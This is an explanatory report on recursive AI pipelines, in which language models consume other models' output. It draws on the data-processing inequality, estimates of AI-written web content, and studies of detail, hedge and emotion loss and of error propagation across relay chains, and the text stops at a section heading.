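# Recursive AI pipelines: what happens when models feed on model output, and the risks for public communication and policy

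## What a recursive AI pipeline is and how its output returns as input

A recursive AI pipeline is a chain of language models in which one model's output becomes another model's input and no person interprets the text in between. One example is office software that passes an automatic meeting summary straight to an email-drafting tool. Another is a chatbot that answers a question from a web page another chatbot wrote. Companies and public bodies build some of these chains to save time. Others form by accident when a model's web search turns up text that another model wrote.

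Human interpretation here means that a person reads the material, understands it well enough to judge it, and can change or refuse it. An official who clicks "approve" on forty summaries in one morning has not interpreted them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to trust AI output without enough scrutiny. Because of this tendency, having a person somewhere in the process is not enough to break the chain.

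### Where a language model gets its information

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because of this randomness, the same input can produce different answers. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same question about the best streamers on the video site Twitch ten times, with the same sources each time, and got ten different answers.

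The probabilities come from training. Developers run very large amounts of text, mostly from the internet, through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network (the weights) whenever the predictions are wrong. The weights then normally stay fixed while people use the model. They contain a great deal of general information but no index of where it came from, so a model answering from its weights alone cannot attribute the answer to a particular training document.

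Any information newer or more specific than what a model learned in training must be supplied in its context, the text it receives before it answers, including the user's question, the developer's instructions and any attached files. Retrieval automates this by having software search for documents and add them to the context. One model's output can therefore reach another model through the context, either directly or through a search, or shape a future model's weights through training.

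### One consultation, three routes

Suppose a transport ministry asks the public about ending late buses in rural districts and receives 4,000 replies. Eleven come from kidney patients whose dialysis sessions finish after the proposed last bus. The ministry processes the replies with three models in sequence, and an official clicks "approve" at each step. The first model summarises the replies and reduces those eleven to "some respondents mentioned access to healthcare". The second drafts the minister's briefing from the summary and shortens the phrase to "some concerns about access". The third uses the briefing to write a press release, which states that the public broadly accepts the change.

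The case is invented, but researchers have built pipelines with the same structure. In *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026), a "Collector" model writes a neutral report on a text, an "Evaluator" assesses the report, and a "Decider" assigns a label using only the assessment, not the original text.

A **hand-off** is a point where the ministry's software passes one model's output to the next model. Hand-offs take seconds, and only someone with access to the system's logs can inspect them. Even that person may see only part of the pipeline. Neumann and Singh point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each organisation in an AI supply chain can generally see only the components it manages. If the ministry buys its summariser from one company and its briefing tool from another, neither supplier can see the dialysis patients disappear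 from the text.

The **search** route begins when the ministry publishes the release and a search engine indexes the page, often within days. A resident asks a chatbot whether anyone objected to the new timetable. The chatbot's search tool retrieves the release, and the chatbot answers that the public broadly accepted the timetable. A single page can be enough to shape an answer. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) records a case in which both chatbots repeated false claims from a blog that a journalist had made up. This route is easier to inspect than a hand-off because chatbots often cite the pages they retrieve and anyone can open them. But the page doesn't include the 4,000 replies, and it usually doesn't disclose that a model wrote the text.

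**Training** is the slowest route. About once a month, Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation, archives a large sample of the public web, which AI developers filter for training text. The press release might affect a new model many months later. This route is also the hardest to observe, because developers have incentives to keep information about their systems private and the finished model's weights do not identify the release as a source.

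A shorter training loop can run inside one organisation. IBM's *Downstream retraining risk for AI* describes companies that retrain a model on the output of their own applications without proper human vetting, so that bad output enters the training data and produces more bad output. The ministry would do this if it tuned its summariser on last year's summaries. Over repeated generations, such training can lead to model collapse, in which models first stop reproducing rare cases and later become less accurate overall.

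Recursive self-improvement, despite the similar name, is a different loop, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce more capable AI systems. People judge the result by whether the new system performs better. In the ministry's pipeline, text circulates without anyone trying to improve a model, and the models can stay the same for years. The two loops overlap when a developer deliberately trains a new model on an older model's output.

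### The data-processing inequality

A more capable model at the end of the ministry's chain could not recover the dialysis patients' letters from the press release alone. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory.

Call the replies X, the summary Y and the briefing Z. The theorem applies when X leads to Y and Y leads to Z with no side door: once the summary is fixed, nothing else about the replies affects the briefing. Mathematicians call this a Markov chain and write it X → Y → Z. The theorem then states:

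$$I(X;Z) \leq I(X;Y)$$

Mutual information, written I, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The formula is $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, where H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. The briefing cannot contain more information about the replies than the summary did.

Tulsiani (2025) proves this in *Information and Coding Theory* by considering how much Y and Z together reveal about X. Z depends on X only through Y, so once Y is known, Z adds no information about X, and the pair reveals exactly I(X;Y). Z alone cannot reveal more than the pair, so it reveals at most I(X;Y).

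Suppose each model in the pipeline reverses a yes-or-no fact, such as whether most respondents opposed the change, one time in ten, independently of the others. If both answers are equally likely at the start, the replies give the answer with certainty and so carry 1 bit of information about it. The summary retains 0.53 bits, the briefing 0.32 and the press release 0.20. The press release is still right about three times in four, so a reader who checked a handful of cases might well notice nothing wrong.

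The loss can also be zero. In Tulsiani's example, a coin has one of two possible biases, and someone who wants to know which one can keep only the number of heads and discard the sequence of tosses without losing anything relevant. Similarly, a correct tally of ayes and noes would be enough for a minister who wanted only the tally, but it would not help one who wanted to know about dialysis. Whether a summary is good enough depends on the question someone later uses it to answer, and the model writing the summary often does not have that question.

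Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the theorem to messages between language models. They argue that a system with the full context could always generate the message itself and then do whatever the recipient would have done with it, so its lowest achievable error cannot be higher than the recipient's. They also compared a single model with a sequential chain of models on questions that require several steps of reasoning, giving both the same budget of tokens for intermediate reasoning. At 500 tokens, the single model averaged 39.0% correct across four models and two question sets, and the chain averaged 37.6%. At 100 tokens, the chain averaged 36.4% and the single model 29.0%. Tran and Kiela attribute this reversal to a budget too small for either system to reason usefully.

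The single model's lead is narrow, and the theory allows a chain to do better. The inequality compares a message with all the information in the full context, but real models use long contexts poorly. A model that receives all 4,000 replies at once may miss the eleven letters, which a chain might find by working through batches of fifty and extracting every medical point. According to *PACE* (2026), Tran and Kiela's bound holds when the total token budget is fixed and the single model's reasoning does not get worse as its context grows. The bound may not apply to tasks that need split contexts or external tools.

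The inequality also does not prevent a later model from adding knowledge from its weights, which are a separate input. The weights may well contain the fact that dialysis patients depend on late buses, and the press-release model could write a true sentence saying so. That sentence would not be evidence that anybody wrote to the ministry about it, and a reader could not tell whether it came from the weights or from what people wrote.

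The cleaner remedy is to let the briefing model open the original replies. The briefing then no longer depends on them only through the summary, so the theorem does not apply. The briefing can now include details the summary left out, although the model may not open the replies that contain them.

### How much web text models already write

The search and training routes matter more as machine-written text takes up more of the web. Current estimates of the AI-generated share of online content are far below early forecasts. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a 2022 report by Europol, the EU's police agency, that predicted the share would reach 90% by 2026. The current estimates differ partly because some count new pages and others count everything online.

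About half of new English-language articles online are primarily AI-generated, according to the best-known estimate, Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. Graphite ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 articles from Common Crawl and averaged the results. The AI-generated share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and 48% within two years, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Graphite has a commercial interest in the subject because it is a marketing agency that sells search optimisation, including help with appearing in chatbots' answers, which GPTZero's *How Much of the Web is Being Written by AI?* calls "answer engine optimization". GPTZero made one of the three detectors. Druck and Smith, of *RAG Collapse*, are Graphite's chief AI officer and chief executive. Graphite published its classifications but withheld the articles' addresses,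 so outsiders cannot easily recheck them. Its guess that the share levelled off because AI articles do badly in search deserves more caution than the count.

In an academic study, Dolezal and colleagues classified roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, a lower figure but for a different population (abstract in FlowingData, *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated*, 2026).

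Estimates for the whole web, including old pages, disagree more sharply. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI authorship in 10% of English-language pages collected in July 2026. The figure was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's launch, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages and estimated that about 24% were AI-generated or AI-edited in August 2026, a share rising by 8.1 percentage points a year. Its estimate for English pages alone was 32.8%, more than three times Pew's 10%.

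Both teams sampled Common Crawl and used Open Pangram, a detector trained on labelled examples of human and AI text. For pages containing English, Visokay and colleagues added a second detector, which measures how predictable the wording is to a language model. They then corrected for detection errors, counting every flag on a page archived before 2022 as a false alarm and using collections of known AI text to estimate how much the detectors miss. They fault Pew for reporting uncorrected flags, but correction alone does not explain the difference between the two studies' estimates. If Open Pangram detects about 72% of AI text in English, as their benchmarks suggest, and wrongly flags 1% of human pages, Pew's 10% rises only to about 13%. Pew probably used a stricter cut-off, since it reports a false-alarm rate of around 1% on pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% for English-only pages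 in the other study. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters.

Detectors do well on easy cases. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three of them in 2026. Of 495 human passages, two detectors wrongly flagged none and the third wrongly flagged 19. All three caught nearly every passage that a model wrote from a plain prompt, but they missed 10% to 18% when the model imitated a particular author's style, and about a quarter or more in scientific writing. Graphite measured its own error rates, all below 2% on average, using plainly prompted articles, so its count may miss deliberately disguised text. By contrast, in the study by Visokay and colleagues, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022, so the raw flags need correcting. Common Crawl also underrepresents sites behind paywalls and logins, including many newspapers.

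A reasonable estimate is that AI writes a third to a half of new English-language web pages, and that a tenth to a third of all English-language pages are AI-written. The share is much lower on government sites. Pew found signs of AI authorship on about 1% of pages with .gov addresses in 2026, while Visokay and colleagues estimated 5.8%, up from 2.5% in early 2024.

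## What a text loses when models relay it to one another

The data-processing inequality rules out recovering lost information from a relayed text alone, but it doesn't show how much a real model loses or which details go first. Researchers measure these losses with transmission chains. They give a model a text and an instruction, pass its output to a fresh copy with the same instruction, repeat many times, and compare each version with the original. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the design with people in 1932, and children play it as the telephone game.

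### One operation, repeated

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, write a single step of such a chain as

$$s_{t+1} \sim T(s_t \mid C)$$

Here $s_t$ is the text after t steps, C is the fixed instruction, and T is the model, treated as an operator that takes in one text and assigns a probability to every possible output text. The sign ∼ means that the next text is drawn at random according to those probabilities. The model keeps no memory between steps. Because the same operator acts each time, a tendency too slight to notice in one output can add up over many steps.

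In the simplest case, models repeatedly rephrase a single sentence. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with several models, rephrasing each sentence 50 times. When a model always chose its most probable next token, the chain soon started repeating itself. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With random sampling, the chains kept producing different wordings for much longer. Alternating between two models or two prompts added more variety, though some sentences still recurred.

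Geng and colleagues also prove a result related to the data-processing inequality. If the same operator processes two different collections of texts, each pass leaves them no easier to tell apart statistically than before. The collections need not merge completely, since texts can settle into separate loops.

Where texts that started out different do drift towards the same state, that state is an attractor. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, turned the idea into something measurable. They took a property of a text, such as its length, and fitted a straight line that predicts its value at the end of a 50-step chain from its value in the original:

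$$\text{final} = I + s \times \text{initial}$$

I is the line's intercept and s is its slope. Repeatedly applying the formula to its own result leads to a fixed point at I/(1 − s), as long as s lies between −1 and 1. The strength of the pull toward that point is 1 − s. If I is 40 words and s is 0.2, a 100-word text is 60 words long after one chain, 52 after two and 50.4 after three, while a 10-word text grows to 42, 48.4 and 49.7. Both approach 50 words, with each chain removing 80% of the remaining distance.

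Perez and colleagues ran these chains on 20 human-written texts with six models, most of them small and all of them now old. Toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, quickly fell to almost nothing. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B made them longer. The pull was weakest when models were told to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, stronger when they were told to take inspiration from it, and strongest when they were told to continue it.

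A single straight line describes these results only crudely. With the two Llama models, for instance, the positivity of the texts split into two clusters, which a single fixed point cannot represent. But the experiments do show why testing one output at a time can mislead. On the "take inspiration" task, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step but more toxic after nine, so a developer who compared single outputs to choose a model for a long chain would have picked the more toxic one.

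### A news item after 100 relays

Ghafouri and Ferrara looked at content as well as tone. They used Gemini 3.0 Flash, one of Google's faster models, at its default settings, and ran 100 separate chains of 100 steps for each text. Every step used the same instruction: "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." After the last step, they used one more call to ask the model to share the result with a human reader.

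Their first text was an invented 195-word news article about the city of Riverside's plan to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. They marked 26 details in it and tracked each one. On average, 8.8 details survived, in a text of about 50 words. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the count levelled off near nine. The final model call, which produced a version for a human reader, restored almost none of the lost details.

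The city's name survived in every chain, and the council's name survived in half of them. Dates survived 35% of the time and the 6–3 council vote 30%. Percentages, quotations, durations, claims and hedges each survived less than 25% of the time. Half the chains had lost each of these details within one to three steps, and hedges and claims within one.

Ghafouri and Ferrara call this compression without substitution, meaning that the model deletes details without replacing them. But the relayed article that they later showed to readers also adds and changes details. The original said that construction would begin in January, and the relayed version says January 2024, a year that appears nowhere in the source. In the original, a councillor who voted against the plan pointed to an earlier parks project that ran 40% over budget. The relayed version leaves out the councillor and says that the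 library project itself faces "potential budget overruns of up to 40%". Someone counting surviving details would count that 40% as preserved, and a reader who searched the original for the figure would find it.

A second sample has the same fault. Someone wrote a flat social media post about moving to Seattle for a new job and gave 15 March as their last day at the old one. After 100 relays, 15 March had become the new job's start date, and the writer was looking for housing near a light rail line, which the original post had never mentioned.

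### Why hedges vanish while overconfident texts soften

For their second study, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts on whether artificial sweeteners help with weight, ranging from extremely hedged to absurdly certain. On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the originals scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 relays, all ten scored close to 4.4, and the range had shrunk from 4.81 points to 0.60. The average gap between the five milder texts and the five stronger ones fell from 3.06 points to 0.25. This convergence corresponds to an attractor strength of roughly 0.92 on the measure that Perez and colleagues use.

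The same edit can make hedged claims firmer and confident claims milder. The library article lost its hedges, which presumably made its claims firmer, while the confident texts here became milder. Hedges such as "might conceivably" and boosters such as "undeniably" are both modifiers, and a model that is shortening a text can drop either without changing the main statement. The plain sentence that remains is firmer than a heavily hedged one and milder than a boast. One of the most assertive originals called sweeteners "undeniably the superior substitutes for sugar" and the results "certain and beyond question". Its relayed version states only that people use them to reduce calories and manage their weight.

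The two studies also measured different things. The first checked whether particular hedges remained, and the second scored the tone of a whole text. A text can lose all its original hedges and still score in the middle of the scale.

If a guess and a well-established result are both worded with the same moderate confidence, readers can no longer tell from the wording how good the evidence is.

The content converged less than the tone. The relayed version of a hedged text still describes the effect on weight loss as inconclusive, and the relayed version of a boastful one still says that sweeteners help. The relayed version of the hedged text also adds the claim that people typically cancel out the saved calories by eating more later in the day, where the original had suggested only that "preferences might simply shift elsewhere".

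In ordinary journalism, the shift is mostly toward firmer claims. *The Broken Telephone Changes Tone*, a 2026 paper, put 600 BBC News articles through 12 rounds of translation into another language and back, in 17 combinations of languages, models and chain layouts. Hedges became less common. Words that point to evidence became more common, as did factive words such as "revealed", which present what follows as true. The opposite shift, in which models tone down boasts, stands out less, probably because news reports contain few boasts. The articles also became more formal and used the active voice less, and they lost a disproportionate number of the passive phrases that name who did something ("by the council"), so the final versions gave readers less information about who acted.

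### Viewpoints, arguments and feelings

The third text in Ghafouri and Ferrara's series described three views of how organisations should handle personal data. One stressed the benefits of wide access, another the risks, and the third the effect on public trust. By their count, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained after 100 relays. All of the original texts acknowledged that the choice involves trade-offs, compared with 59% of the final ones.

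The 0.91 probably overstates the loss, because a view counted as present only if at least two of its keywords remained, and a paraphrase can keep the view without the keywords. The version shown to readers lists three numbered trade-offs that still mention benefits, risks and trust. But it no longer attributes views to people, as the original did with "some observers suggest" and "others note", and it presents a framework for managing data with no sign of disagreement. A language model acting as judge also found this change, rating the texts 1.33 out of 5 for framework-style presentation at the start and 3.29 at the end. It found only a small increase in advocacy, from 1.04 to 1.88.

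The fourth study tested which arguments survive when several compete for space. One text discussed whether to allow apartment buildings in areas zoned for single houses, and another whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Each text gave four arguments of similar length. Two were strong, meaning persuasive and likely to occur to people unprompted, such as the cost of housing. The two weak ones were valid but less likely to come to mind, such as the carbon emissions of spread-out suburbs. Each argument's score was the share of its eight key terms still in the text. Strong arguments ended at 0.25 and weak ones at 0.14, while arguments for and against the proposals scored almost the same, at 0.19 and 0.20.

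Weak arguments survived much better when relayed alone. The emissions argument kept 0.34 of its terms alone but only 0.14 when relayed with other arguments. The free speech argument kept more with others (0.27) than alone (0.18). Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that competition hurts weak arguments most. That is plausible, but their direct test compared only eight arguments and was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). If they are right, the dialysis patients' point in the ministry's consultation is the kind that would be lost first, since few other respondents would think of it.

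Relaying can also reduce arguments to their labels. The relayed text about the speaker mentions "a four-pillar framework: Free Expression, Educational Value, Physical Safety, and Institutional Reputation" but gives no reason for any of the pillars.

Strong emotions also weakened. Five versions of the post about moving to Seattle ranged from flat to frantic. On a seven-point scale of emotional intensity, the frantic version fell from 6.75 to 3.65, and the second most intense fell from 5.05 to 1.50, below a version that had started out mild. In another set of posts, each expressed one emotion, and the table shows how often a language model acting as judge still recognised it.

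| Original emotion | After 100 relays | After one more rewrite for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anxiety and anger in the text changed little over 100 relays, but a single rewrite for a human reader then turned much of both into hope, even though the instruction did not ask for a cheerful tone. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that training a model to be helpful also teaches it to be positive when it addresses people. If they are right, the last step before publication deserves extra attention, at least when the text expresses complaints or fears.

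The figures for disgust need more caution. The judge had to choose one of five emotions, with no neutral option, so it had to assign an emotion even to a post that no longer expressed one. Of the posts that originally expressed disgust, it labelled 61% as hope. Separate ratings of each emotion do show some real change, though, with hope in those posts rising from 1.36 to 2.95 out of 5.

### When the instruction is to keep everything

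Ghafouri and Ferrara used a prompt that called for some of the losses they found. A model told to share "the important parts" has to leave something out, and the next model gets the same request for what remains. Their experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of relaying from the effect of asking for a summary 100 times. They also used only one model.

The losses come early enough to matter in real pipelines, hardly any of which have 100 steps. The ministry's has three. Half the chains had dropped a typical hedge after one step, and by the tenth step the judge recognised disgust in only 16% of the posts that had expressed it. Three steps with this instruction would probably remove most hedges. But the framework language in the privacy text built up gradually over the whole chain, so a short pipeline would show less of it.

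Translation is a better test of relaying itself, because a translator is supposed to keep everything. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models, with seven to nine billion weights, translate English documents of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. They instructed the models to preserve all the original meaning. In one chain through Thai, the original report was about a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a £50,000 car. By round 10 a bus had been fined $50,000. By round 50 the bus was getting $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it, and by round 100 the compensation went to a small car and there had been an explosion. As with the 40% in the library article, the number remained after its meaning had changed.

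Mohamed and colleagues measured accuracy by having another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check each statement in the output against the original. On news articles, accuracy fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French with one model, and more than five times as fast with the other. They suggest this is because the models had seen much less Thai in training. When each round went through both French and Thai, with the two models taking turns at random, accuracy fell about as fast as when the weaker model worked alone through Thai, and only about 6% of the statements still matched the original after ten rounds.

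Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less probable token, helped. At a temperature near zero, accuracy in the French chains dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at 1.0 it kept falling. The stuck chains of Geng and colleagues suggest why. A model that always makes the same choice soon reaches a wording that translates back into itself. The chain then stops losing information, but it does not regain what the first rounds lost. A stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail also preserved more of the content, though not all of it.

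Newer models translate better, but unevenly. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash has an overall average of 86.7, the next best model has 71.9, and many others are below 60. Gemini 3 Flash also dropped two-thirds of the details in the library article. This suggests that the request for "the important parts" caused much of that loss, since the model can evidently preserve meaning through several steps when that is the task.

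Office work often involves reorganising a file while keeping its contents. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on such editing in 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. Every task was paired with its reverse. In one, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, and a fresh session merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original. Ten such round trips make a chain of 20 edits.

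Software written for each type of document then compared the result with the original, so the scoring did not rely on a language model. For a recipe, the software ignores a change in the order of the ingredients but penalises a change from 200 to 800 grams of butter.

After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 80.9% of the content, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%. The average across all 19 models was about half. Gemini 3 Flash, which was so strong at translation, preserved only 35.8%. Results also varied by field. Most models handled Python code without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98%, the threshold for calling a model ready, in only 11 of the 52 fields. Four of the models scored slightly worse when given basic tools for reading and writing files and running code.

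The library article settled at about nine details, but GPT-5.4 was still losing content from these documents after 100 edits, although more slowly than at first. By then it had preserved 58.7% of the content. The size of the text probably explains much of the difference. A 50-word summary has little left to lose and is easy to repeat, while a long file offers new chances for error each time a model rewrites it. Over 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of the content in 1,000-token documents and 59.9% in 10,000-token documents.

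Most of this loss was sudden, though averages make it look gradual. About 80% of it came from round trips in which the score fell by 10 points or more. GPT-5.4 had at least one such drop in 55% of its 20-edit chains. Someone who checked the first few outputs would often have found them nearly perfect.

The kind of error also changed with the strength of the model. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest ones mostly kept it but made it wrong. A wrong figure in a ledger is much harder to spot than a missing page, so a better model's errors can be fewer but harder to catch.

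These results describe models from the spring of 2026 and earlier. OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT-5.4 in 16 months, so newer models probably lose less. The test also covers only edits that can be undone, on documents whose structure software can read. But the main objection to the summary chains, that the models were asked to leave things out, doesn't apply to this test. Nobody asked these models to omit anything, and even the three leading ones lost or damaged a quarter of the content on average.

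### What readers notice

Finally, Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people online for each of the five topics. Participants read either the original texts or versions that had been relayed 100 times and rewritten for a human reader.

Readers of the original library article scored 81% on four factual questions, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. This difference mainly reflects what the relayed text lacked and has little to do with memory. Only 2% of its readers gave the right number of new jobs and 1% named the councillor who objected, because the relayed article mentioned neither. The jobs question offered "This information was not provided" as an answer, but choosing it counted as an error. Readers partly noticed the missing information, rating the relayed article 2.86 out of 7 for giving them enough information, compared with 3.49 for the original.

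The most worrying result was that readers trusted the relayed texts about sweeteners more than the originals, whether the original was hedged or assertive. Trust rose from 3.56 to 4.30 out of 7 for the hedged text and from 3.19 to 4.36 for the assertive one. But both originals were exaggerated. Hardly anyone writes that it is "perhaps theoretically possible to view artificial sweeteners as vague alternatives to sugar", so readers may have preferred the relayed versions because they were normal prose. Without a third group reading an ordinary paragraph by a person, the study cannot show that relaying makes a sensible text more credible.

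Relayed text did worse on some measures. Readers' agreement that the text about the campus speaker presented both sides fairly dropped from 6.46 to 4.46, and they found the relayed social media posts much less genuine. Support for the library project and for hosting the speaker stayed about the same, although readers felt less sure of their view on the speaker. They also gave more weight to physical safety, even though it took up no more of the relayed text than the other three considerations. Each relayed group saw one sample text per original, so some of these differences may come from the particular sample.

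Readers were also more willing to share the hedged sweetener text after models had relayed it. Their agreement that they would share it with someone considering sweeteners rose from 3.19 to 4.20 out of 7. The relayed version included an added claim about eating more later in the day.

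## How factual errors pass between stages, and what a second model catches

An added claim, like the one about eating more later in the day, passes to the next model along with the true ones. The simplest way to estimate how such errors build up is to multiply probabilities. If each stage passes on a fact correctly with probability 0.98, the fact is still correct after n stages with probability $0.98^n$, which is 0.90 for five stages and 0.67 for twenty.

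The calculation assumes that every stage is equally reliable, that errors at different stages are independent, and that no stage repairs an earlier mistake. These assumptions can be badly wrong. In the editing test by Laban and colleagues, GPT-5.4 preserved 71.5% of the content over 20 edits, or an average of 98.3% per edit. If that rate had held, 19% would have remained after 100 edits, but the measured figure was 58.7%.

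This is probably partly because some facts are harder to pass on than others. In the extreme case, every stage would get the same 2% of facts wrong. The first stage would then introduce all the errors, the other nineteen would add none, and 98% of the facts would still be correct at the end.

Repair also changes the result. Suppose each stage spoils a correct fact with probability e = 0.02 and corrects a wrong one with probability r = 0.2. However long the chain, the share of correct facts then settles at

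$$\frac{r}{e+r} = \frac{0.2}{0.22} \approx 0.91$$

A model can correct an error only if something reveals it, such as a contradiction in the text, knowledge in the model's weights or access to the original source. One error can also produce others. If a model calculates a growth rate from a wrong sales figure, the text then contains two wrong numbers that are consistent with each other.

### A chain that repaired errors and a chain that hid them

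Two studies from 2026 tracked errors through short pipelines and reached nearly opposite conclusions. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) examined hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported, in chains of two or three models. The models answered questions on ten general subjects, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote a new version.

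Software split each answer into single claims and compared them with reference facts. It combined the result with a language model's judgment to give a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The score is not the share of claims that are false. Across three models, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

Both measures can fall together because a model can lower its hallucination score by removing claims. From one answer to the next, models corrected 35.2% of the claims the study tracked, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% wrong and made 7.3% worse. They also deleted 11.4% and "overcorrected" 3.8%, meaning they distorted or needlessly removed true claims.

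The fall to 0.272 doesn't isolate the effect of adding stages. Each model's average score exactly matches that of one position, so GPT-5.3 evidently always wrote first in the main experiment and LLaMA-3-70B always wrote last in the three-model chains. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, final scores ranged from 0.263 with LLaMA last to 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. GPT-5.3 still scored better in last place (0.338) than in first (about 0.42), so revising earlier answers seems to help. With GPT-5.3 last, accuracy was about 0.79, the same as at the start of the chain. The small loss of accuracy may therefore come from how LLaMA rewrites text and have little to do with the number of stages.

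Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a financial pipeline in which each model after the first saw only the previous model's text. A "Researcher" extracted figures from company filings, an "Analyst" calculated changes and ratios, a "Writer" turned them into a report, and a "Reviewer" checked the report for internal consistency. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, played all four roles. After the Researcher's step, software altered 346 figures across 140 questions, shifting dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

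In one example, the Researcher's text gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from the incorrect figure, and the Writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions. The Reviewer, which has no source documents, approves the result as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning".

Singh and Pawar describe this as a path through four states. The error starts as a raw fact, becomes part of a derived figure, then part of a narrative, and ends up "invisible" inside an approved conclusion. They looked for the planted errors at every stage with GPT-4o, which had no sources and could judge only whether a figure seemed suspicious, and with a simple program that compared the numbers in the text with the correct ones.

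| Text checked | GPT-4o without sources | Matching program with correct values | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher (raw fact) | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst (derived figure) | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer (narrative) | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer ("invisible") | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the fall happens when raw figures are turned into calculations, and the Reviewer's step changes little. In the final reports, 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) were caught by neither detector.

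Some of these errors may have gone undetected because the Writer left them out. When Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline on another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no checks, only 60.7% of the planted figures were still in the final reports. An omitted figure can't mislead a reader, although a conclusion based on it may remain. The falling detection rates therefore probably overstate how much harder the errors become to detect.

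### What the escape probabilities measure

The study's best-known numbers come from the Gemini pipeline, where Singh and Pawar placed a gate at each of the three hand-offs. Each gate was a matching program that held the correct values, marked wrong figures and passed a correction to the next model. The share of planted errors that a gate failed to catch, called the escape probability, was 24.6% between Researcher and Analyst, 48.3% between Analyst and Writer, and 89.3% between Writer and Reviewer.

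Of the errors, 23.1% got past all three gates. If the gates had missed errors independently, the share would have been 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, or 10.6%. The gates mostly caught the same errors. The one after the Researcher caught 75.4%, and the other two together added only 1.5 percentage points.

The 23.1% is close to the 23.7% that escaped detection in the earlier experiment only by coincidence, since that experiment used a different model, no gates and a different pair of detectors. The share of errors left in the gated pipeline's final reports was lower, at 16.2%, because an error that no gate catches can still drop out of the text.

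The 89.3%, like the other two escape probabilities, is a share of the original 346 errors, so it counts errors that had already gone from the text. Only about 85 were left when the text reached the last gate, which caught 37 of them. A little more than half of the errors in the Writer's prose therefore escaped. Singh and Pawar describe nearly nine in ten errors as unrecoverable by then, which their data do not support.

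### Why the results differ

The chains in *Hallucination Cascade* covered textbook subjects. The original question contained no facts, so the corrections must have come from the models' weights, which hold plenty of information about photosynthesis. The weights are much less likely to hold one company's costs for one year, and a figure that is 15% too high looks plausible. In the financial pipeline, the models after the Researcher also had no access to the filings.

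The studies also gave models different tasks. Jamshidi and colleagues had each model rewrite the same answer, so a wrong claim stayed in roughly the same form and the next model could reconsider it. In the financial pipeline, each model turned the text into something new, and the Analyst's calculations removed the easiest way to spot the error. One study also followed errors that models made on their own, while the other planted them.

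The ministry's consultation is much more like the financial pipeline. No model's weights contain the comments from 4,000 residents about late buses, and the press-release model receives only the briefing. If the summariser reports 1,900 objections instead of 2,900, no later model has information that contradicts the figure.

### Checking at each hand-off or only at the end

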